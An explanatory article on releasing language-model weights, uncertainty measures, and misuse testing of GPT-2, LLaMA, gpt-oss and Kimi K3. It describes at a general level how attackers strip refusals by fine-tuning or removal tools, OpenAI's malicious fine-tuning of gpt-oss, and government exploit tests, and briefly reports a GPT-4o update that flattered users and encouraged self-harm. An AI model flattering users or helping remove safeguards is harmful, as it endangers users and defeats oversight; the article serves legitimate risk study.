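# Open-weight release of language models, and what outsiders can measure in closed ones

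## Model weights, levels of access and measures of uncertainty

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, a small piece at a time. Its output depends mainly on its weights, the numbers it learns when its developer trains it on a large body of text. The full version of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 1.5 billion weights, and the largest version of Meta's LLaMA (2023) has 65 billion. Anyone with the weights and the code that runs them can operate the model, and the weights are as easy to copy as any other computer file, so a developer has to decide who gets them. Some developers put the weights online for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers, where customers send in text and get text back.

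People disagree about the benefits and risks of releasing a model's weights, and about how much outsiders can learn without them. Anyone who has the weights can study the model's internal workings, but can also alter the model and run it unmonitored. Many ways of examining a model require reading or changing the numbers inside it as it runs, which a hosted service usually doesn't allow. How much this limits outsiders depends on how well the model's visible output can substitute for that internal access. One practical test is whether someone who sees the internal numbers can identify wrong answers better than someone who sees only the text.

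### One question, step by step

When a user asks "What is the capital of Australia?", the program first splits the question into tokens, which Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) describes as pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every layer, the program combines the vectors with that layer's weights and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called a hidden state. In a large model, a hidden state typically contains several thousand numbers, and a person could not tell from looking at them that the question was about Australia.

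After the last layer, the program turns the final hidden state into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but suppose there were three, with a logit of 4 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 1 for "Melbourne". To get probabilities, the program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, and divides each result by their sum. The probabilities are 0.705 for Canberra, 0.260 for Sydney and 0.035 for Melbourne. The log-probabilities are the natural logarithms of these figures, about −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35.

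The program then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next token. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treat that sum as the simplest measure of a model's confidence in an answer. Long answers have lower totals than short ones, so a common variant divides by the number of tokens.

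What an outsider sees along the way depends on where the model runs.

| Point in the computation | Downloaded model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Everything that goes in | The customer's own text, but not what the provider may add to it |
| Hidden states | All of them, open to reading and to change | Normally nothing |
| Logits and probabilities | The whole vocabulary, at every step | Varies by service, from nothing to a partial list of log-probabilities |
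| Output text | As many samples as the hardware allows | As many samples as the customer pays for, within the provider's limits |

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that a hosted service can add layers such as content filters on top of the model, and that the provider can change the model without notice. A researcher who measures a hosted system in March and again in June may therefore not be measuring the same thing. A downloaded copy stays the same for as long as the researcher keeps the files.

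### Levels of access

Someone who sees only the text has to ask repeatedly to find out how strongly the model favours Canberra. Twenty random draws from the example above would give Canberra about fourteen times, Sydney about five times and Melbourne perhaps once. Log-probabilities give the same information more exactly, from a single run. Kang and colleagues call text-only access black-box, access to some internal signals such as log-probabilities grey-box, and access to weights and hidden states white-box. They classify 35 methods of estimating uncertainty on this scale: 11 need only text, 11 need token probabilities and 13 need white-box access. The boundaries between these categories are a little unclear. They count P(True) as black-box, but it involves asking the model whether its own answer is correct and taking the probability of the token "True", a number the text does not contain.

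Fine-tuning through an API is hard to place on this scale. An API is the interface through which a customer's program exchanges text with a hosted model, and fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes its weights. Some providers let customers upload examples and use the resulting model, but keep both the old and new weights on their own servers. Customers can therefore change how the model behaves without seeing any of its hidden states.

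Releasing a model's full weights makes everything in the table's middle column available, at least in principle. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which is whether someone can use it. Their example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are free to download. Running it at reduced numerical precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which Solaiman and colleagues price at $200,000 or more, excluding servers. Some small models, however, run on a personal computer.

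Even the full weights don't show how a model was built. Outsiders need the training data to tell whether the model worked out an answer or whether that answer appeared word for word in the data. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, training data can help to explain a model's outputs, but replicating the model takes nearly all of its components and a record of how the developer built it.

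### Open-weight, open-source and closed

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer, whether only the developer's staff can use it or outsiders can reach it through a hosted service.

"Open-source" is a stronger term than "open-weight", although press reports and company announcements often use it for any downloadable model. The board of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, approved a definition for AI in October 2024, according to the organization's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev*. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough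 information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the developer cannot share some of the data, a full description of it is enough. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, among the systems that qualify, and Llama and Mixtral among those that do not.

Most of the models in the policy dispute are therefore open-weight but not open-source. The OECD's *AI openness*, using data to April 2025, reports that more than half of all commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) had open weights.

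The weights matter most in that dispute. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, explains why. People who have a model's weights can adapt it to a language its developer neglected, or remove its safeguards, and either costs far less than training a model from scratch. They can also run it on their own machines, which lets a hospital avoid sending patient data to a third party but also means nobody can monitor how a fraudster uses the model. The developer cannot take the weights back after releasing them. Users can sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards with prompts, or remove them by fine-tuning through an API, but the provider can still respond.

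Developers have also tried arrangements between open and closed release, such as giving weights only to vetted researchers or releasing a family of models in stages. One of the two best-known early cases used the first approach, and the other used the second.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to publish the full model. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed possible misuses including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. OpenAI first released only a small version with 124 million parameters (a near-synonym for weights), then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. Meanwhile, it gave larger versions to selected partners to study. OpenAI called this approach staged release, and intended it to leave time after each step to look for harm before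 the next. It released the full model on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

Researchers at Cornell University, one of OpenAI's partners, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. Another partner, a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that fine-tuning could make the model produce propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on by itself.

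OpenAI also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This is hard to interpret because one would expect the same result after nine months if the model was harmless, if the delay worked, or if misuse took place where OpenAI could not see it, a possibility the company acknowledged. The delay did not keep the capability scarce, since by August OpenAI had talked with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

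On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA in four sizes but restricted who could receive it. The licence was noncommercial, and Meta approved researchers in academia, government, civil society and industry case by case. The restriction lasted about a week, until a download link appeared on the message board 4chan on 3 March, as reported in CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Copies spread by torrent, which lets users share files without a central server that could be shut down. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported that one researcher compared the leaked files with the official ones and found them identical. A Meta spokesperson defended the approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up with the worst of both, because the model was still fairly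 closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

In a US Senate letter (June 2023), Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how it had assessed the risk. They granted that open models help outsiders find and fix flaws, but objected to the lack of control. As an example, they cited a request for a note in which the writer poses as someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused and LLaMA fulfilled. Meta had built few refusals into LLaMA, so the model would presumably have written the note even if it had been hosted only on Meta's own servers. The leak did, however, prevent Meta from adding refusals later to copies already in circulation.

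Neither episode showed how much harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Policy writers call this added harm marginal risk.

### Why wrong answers sound right

During training, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to each next token in the training text. This procedure does not check whether the text is true, so a model can write "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as fluently as it writes the correct answer. In 2019, OpenAI noticed that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water in otherwise coherent passages. Researchers call such confident errors hallucinations, and Kang and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to produce them when uncertain, when it would be better to admit ignorance.

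Because an answer's style reveals little about whether it is correct, it would help to give each answer an uncertainty score, a number that is higher the more likely the answer is to be wrong. A clinic or a law firm could set a threshold and have a person check every answer that scores above it. The score can come from log-probabilities, disagreement among repeated answers, hidden states, or asking the model to rate its confidence.

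If a question is ambiguous or has several good answers, a model may spread its probability across many answers even when it has all the relevant knowledge. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty and contrast it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A score meant to catch mistakes should measure epistemic uncertainty, but many scores reflect both kinds.

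### Ranking and calibration

To test whether a score works, researchers collect answers, mark each one right or wrong, and compare the marks with the scores. A strict text match would mark "It's Canberra" wrong if the answer key has "Canberra", so many studies use a second language model to mark the answers, which introduces that model's errors.

Suppose a model answers four questions and states its confidence each time, and the uncertainty score is one minus the confidence.

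| Answer | Marked | Stated confidence | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 98% | 0.02 |
| B | right | 94% | 0.06 |
| C | wrong | 96% | 0.04 |
| D | wrong | 90% | 0.10 |

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Pairing each wrong answer (C and D) with each right one (A and B) gives four pairs. D scores higher than both A and B, while C scores higher than A but lower than B. Three of the four pairs are therefore in the correct order, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The methods that Kang and colleagues tried on 1,000 trivia questions with Meta's Llama 3 8B had AUROCs from 0.523, barely better than guessing, to 0.861.

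Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The four answers fall short of this, since their average confidence is 94.5% and half of them are wrong. A user who trusted every answer above 90% would have accepted C, which is false. However, four answers are far too few to judge calibration properly, and studies group hundreds or thousands by confidence level.

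Calibration and AUROC can change independently. If A, C, B and D instead have confidences of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, their order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.75, but average confidence is now 50% and matches the accuracy. If all four answers have a confidence of 50%, calibration is perfect, since half of them are right. But the score is then useless for finding the wrong ones, because every pair is a tie and a tie counts as half, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

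Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the job. Someone with time to check only the most doubtful tenth of a model's answers just needs the scores to rank the answers well. Someone deciding whether to act on a single answer needs the percentage to match the actual chance that the answer is right. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, provided that a set of marked answers is available. A common technique, Platt scaling, fits a curve that converts raw scores into probabilities of being right. In ordinary use the curve keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change the AUROC.

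## gpt-oss: testing an open model for misuse before its release

In August 2025, nearly six years after releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters but fits on a single data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, from smaller to larger versions, and looked for harm after each release. For gpt-oss, its researchers took a nearly finished copy of the larger model and tried to make it as dangerous as they could before releasing the final weights.

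### Why testing the shipped version is not enough

Developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harms by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this describes only the version the developer ships. In their own tests, gpt-oss as shipped scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, so the score revealed almost nothing about what the model knew. After further training it no longer refused, and it scored above the experts' score of about 20%.

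Few of the protections that a hosted service places around its model remain after the weights are released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that someone with a private copy can leave out the content filters. Refusals are part of the weights, but Casper and colleagues think that developers can at best make them expensive to remove. A release is also permanent. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month.

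Removing safeguards now takes little skill. In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, used purpose-built software to strip them from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 within minutes. The altered models then responded to requests about making a biological weapon and writing malware to steal card data (Curry, 2026, *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes*). In August, the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) described a larger test with FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, in which researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tried.

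Many users don't need the software, because others have already shared altered copies. In May 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). A later search found more than 8,000, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The maker of one removal tool claimed that models altered with it had been downloaded 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

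These figures count listings and downloads, not how many people use the models or for what, and many of the listings are presumably variants of the same few originals. Removing a model's refusals also doesn't make it more capable, so an altered model may answer a question about pathogens incorrectly. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore needs to know how capable someone trying to misuse the model could make it.

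### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues began with a threat model, a description of the attacker they wanted to guard against. They assumed a technically skilled group that could collect specialist training data and spend a seven-figure sum in US dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The last assumption is reasonable, because training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

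OpenAI's researchers then took the role of an attacker, using the company's reinforcement learning system. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that score well. They call the exercise malicious fine-tuning. One part rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while leaving general ability intact. The other trained the model to perform better in a dangerous field. OpenAI did not release the altered weights and published only a general account of the method.

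The fields came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, which covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues left out the last because they considered the model far from dangerous there and doubted that a little extra training would change that. The policy sets a threshold called High in each field. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. In July 2025 OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology, but it had judged o3, also closed, below the threshold. If the altered gpt-oss could not beat o3, that would suggest it was below the threshold too.

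### Biology

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it extra specialist tasks. They scored it on four tests and compared it with o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Experts' mark | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on biological threats | about 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
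| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher |

The altered model did well on questions answerable from text but fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web search. The release may therefore have added a small amount of new capability in biology, as Wallace and colleagues accept.

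The researchers did not fine-tune the other open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, though an attacker could presumably have improved those models as well. The comparison therefore probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. This bias supports the conclusion that the release added little, but it has no bearing on whether gpt-oss was dangerous in absolute terms.

### Cybersecurity

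The cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program or system to find hidden text. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 of the easier challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The altered model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. On longer exercises, which simulate an attack on a whole network, every model scored 0% without hints.

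The extra training helped less than in biology, partly because the original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks and searching the web produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools or abandoning a promising approach too early.

An attacker could also just try more often. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with the formula

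pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts and α reflects how much each further attempt adds. If attempts are independent, α is 1, and a model with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 12 attempts 72% of the time. In practice a model tends to repeat its mistakes, which makes α smaller and further attempts less useful. Their fitted curve put the altered gpt-oss at 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer could perhaps afford that many, but on a live system hundreds of failed break-ins would probably attract attention.

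### From the scores to the release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after malicious fine-tuning. This was a judgment about absolute risk. OpenAI also considered marginal risk, the harm that the release would add. It concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model already scored close to gpt-oss.

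*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues use the same idea, which they call "differential harm". They say they gave it more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because a developer can do so little after publishing weights. Their study covers some of the six steps much better than others.

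| Step | What the analyst should establish | What the gpt-oss study did |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Described a skilled, well-funded attacker in two fields |
| Existing risk | How much harm occurs without open models | Compared models' scores, with no estimate of harm |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm, such as filters or laws | Very little |
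| Marginal risk | What open models add to that harm | Compared gpt-oss with o3 and three open models |
| Ease of defence | How defenders could respond to the new risk | A general call for investment in resilience |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions the result depends on | A long list, including small training sets and noisy scores |

The steps on existing risk and defences matter because the same property of open models can be harmless in one setting and serious in another. Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, since attackers have long had tools for it and defenders can use open models too. They found it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a specific person and run it on a laptop, and plausible defences are hard to find. They also applied the six steps to seven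 earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. One of the seven had shown that open models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but people could already find such information on the internet.

By this standard the gpt-oss study is also incomplete, since it measures how much a model can do but not how much harm would follow. For its biology comparison, the study used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. This was the right choice, because a closed model's safeguards can fail. But the provider can still respond when someone gets past them. Anthropic, for example, banned accounts that had used its closed Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News. Two models with equal scores can therefore pose unequal risks if only one of them is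 open.

Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework is not enough to decide on a release, because it does not weigh risks against benefits. One benefit OpenAI had in mind was health care in places where privacy or cost rules out a hosted service, and gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3 on OpenAI's test of health conversations. Even a modest benefit justifies publishing if the marginal risk is close to zero, but the benefit must also be measured against what was already available. Clinics could already have used Kimi K2 to the extent that attackers could.

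### Small steps and a rising baseline

Suppose the best open model scores 30 on a test of dangerous ability, and a score of 50 would be alarming. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores 2 points higher than the last, each can truthfully report that its release added very little. The tenth model would still score 50, without anyone having decided that a 20-point increase was acceptable.

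During its assessment, OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI judged them competitive with the altered gpt-oss in biology. The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss fell within weeks, although gpt-oss itself was no safer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call OpenAI's standard a moving target for reasons like this.

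Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and respond by checking absolute risk as well. A fixed ceiling on risk stops the series of releases however small the steps are. Another option is to fix the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with older technology such as web search, and against that baseline each release would have to account for the whole rise in risk since open models appeared. A single developer still has a case for the moving baseline, because if equally capable models are already on thousands of computers, holding back one more does not take them away from anyone.

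For gpt-oss, the absolute test seems to meet the objection, since OpenAI found the model below High and did not rely on the comparison alone. But once an open model crosses the threshold, a second developer with an equally capable model would fail the absolute test and pass the marginal one, and Wallace and colleagues don't say which should prevail. They expect this situation to arise, because at the current pace even small open models may reach High. A threshold also applies only to the developer that adopts it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no common standard for when to release weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

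### OpenAI as judge of its own test

OpenAI intended to release the model when it designed and ran the test, set the threshold and decided that the model had passed. But it asked for outside comments from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11.

METR (2025) contributed 17 of the 22 recommendations and has described the limits of its role. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight and regards a ninth, on clear criteria for the High threshold, as only partly addressed.

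That ninth recommendation bears directly on the decision. METR asked what scores would have made the model High. OpenAI replied that it makes such decisions holistically, and later that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. The thresholds matter because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, leaving only the test on errors in published protocols. One outside reviewer suggested dropping that test because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it as a unique signal. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss scored below the experts on this test, but they can't tell whether a model that matched the experts would have counted as High.

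These criticisms have reasonable replies. METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's most urgent recommendations, and METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI reviewed its text. An outside group would probably have run a weaker test because it would have lacked OpenAI's training system. Outsiders can also check the results more easily than for a closed model, since anyone with enough computing power can now fine-tune gpt-oss and see how dangerous it becomes. But they can do this only after the release, when it is too late for a bad result to prevent it. The test therefore deserves more trust as a measurement of the model than as proof that the model met a standard set beforehand.

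### Better tools for the same weights

Wallace and colleagues used the methods of mid-2025, but the weights will still be in circulation when better methods arrive. They relied on fairly simple software around the model, and they cite work in which more elaborate software that divides a task among several agents improved performance. OpenAI describes its cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds. METR points out that its review did not cover better-funded groups. A biology company could retrain the model extensively for legitimate purposes and publish the result, and an attacker could start from that version.

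But the additional methods achieved little. Letting the model answer a biology question several times and taking the most common answer did not help. None of the extra methods tried in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily on general skills before the test, which may explain why further training had limited effect. These results are good evidence that no easy improvement was available in 2025, but weaker evidence about methods not yet invented.

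Another reply is that by the time someone finds a way to get much more out of gpt-oss, newer open models will probably be more capable anyway, so few attackers would bother with the old one. That may well be right, but it depends on open models continuing to improve. Each release looks safer as it ages only because later ones are more capable, and that rise in capability is what makes the whole series worrying.

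### Other open releases

Other developers did not generally adopt OpenAI's test in the months that followed. DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, and according to Özcan and colleagues neither presented a comparable evaluation. Earlier in 2025, Meta had also released its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework, which does not commit the company to publishing one.

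It is less clear whether the developers of 2026's open-weight models ran such tests, partly because a developer can run one and keep the results private. Governments have tested at least one of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, but a government test doesn't show whether the developer tried to make its own model dangerous before publishing the weights.

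## Kimi K3 and the 2026 dispute over open weights

On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Outsiders could use the model before they could download its weights, which Moonshot planned to publish by 27 July. The eleven days in between gave governments time to test the model and the industry time to argue about what should happen next.

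US officials reacted quickly after Kimi K3 beat leading American models on some benchmarks. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the government could sanction Chinese companies for stealing American intellectual property, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's closed model Fable, which means training a model on Fable's outputs. Reports spread that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July, more than 200 startups wrote to the administration to oppose a ban, according to The Indian Express's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

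### What the two governments tested

On 23 July, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the results of a joint test. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity and describes two exercises.

Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into a working attack. It uses 41 flaws, all from after 2023. For each flaw, the model must first reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and write the program's memory at will, then control the order in which the program runs its instructions. At the last stage, the model runs code of its own choosing, which lets an attacker take over the target. The model earns credit for each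 stage it reaches.

The other exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network of about 20 computers. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

The testers compared Kimi K3 with the strongest US models and with Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for cyber tasks in June. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

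| Measure | Leading US models, on average | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws for which the model reached the last stage | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate route to the end. One success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

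Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either exercise. The testers had switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, to measure the most these models could do, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. The 44-point gap on ExploitBench therefore reflects ability and overstates the difference in what an ordinary user could get. A leading US model would probably refuse to build an exploit for someone with no special access, while Kimi K3 would at least try.

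CAISI also ranks models on a common scale, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than other models' because the testers could run only some of their tests on the hosted version, and its position is based on ExploitBench alone. CAISI also doesn't describe any malicious fine-tuning like the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, so the scores are best read as what Kimi K3 could do as Moonshot offered it in July.

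Moonshot had no obligation to wait for these results. The governments could test the model before its weights came out only because Moonshot had put it online first. If the results had been alarming, the governments would have had four days to persuade the Beijing company to change its plans. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot went ahead and released the weights under a custom licence.

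### How far open models are behind

Researchers often measure the gap between open and closed models in months. They take an open model, find the closed model that it matches on the same tests, and count the time between the two releases.

AISI did this for cyber skills before it tested Kimi K3. It found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in the newsletter *Import AI 465* that on 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap was somewhat longer on the 32-step network attack, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. Open models therefore seem further behind at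 chaining skills over a long task than at the individual skills.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. That lag is shorter than AISI's figure for the same year. Open models may therefore have been closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking, although the two groups used different tests and methods.

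An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still score much lower. If closed models gain 2 points a month on some test, an open model five months behind will score 10 points lower. If their gains speed up to 8 points a month, the same lag will mean a difference of 40 points. Something like this may explain why Kimi K3 scored so far below the US models on ExploitBench. AISI's figures include advances in closed models only up to February 2026, and it cautioned that they do not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps that followed with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In a later round of testing, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

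If the lag holds, it gives some warning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the lag at about six months and expects it to last. He argues that when a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, people have that long to prepare before anyone can download it. But the warning helps only if people use the time, and six months is not long to find and repair weaknesses in software that hospitals or water companies have run for decades.

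### The letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, the day after the government test, 25 companies and groups including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM published an open letter to American policymakers, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. The signatories ask lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give startups and researchers more access to computing power. They accept that a developer loses control of its weights after releasing them and that altered versions are hard to trace. More than 270 organizations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

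Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, declined to sign. In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, he agreed with much of the letter but disputed two of its arguments.

| Argument | The signatories' case | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices | Agrees |
| Competition | Many companies can adapt the same model, which brings down prices for models, cloud computing and applications | Agrees, at least for some uses |
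| Customer control | Customers can keep their own data, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier | Agrees |
| Scrutiny by many | A wide community can find weaknesses and develop safeguards | Doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |
| Defence | Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability | Thinks it at least as likely that attackers gain more |
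| Single points of failure | If everyone relies on a few closed models, a breach or fault in one affects everyone | No direct reply |

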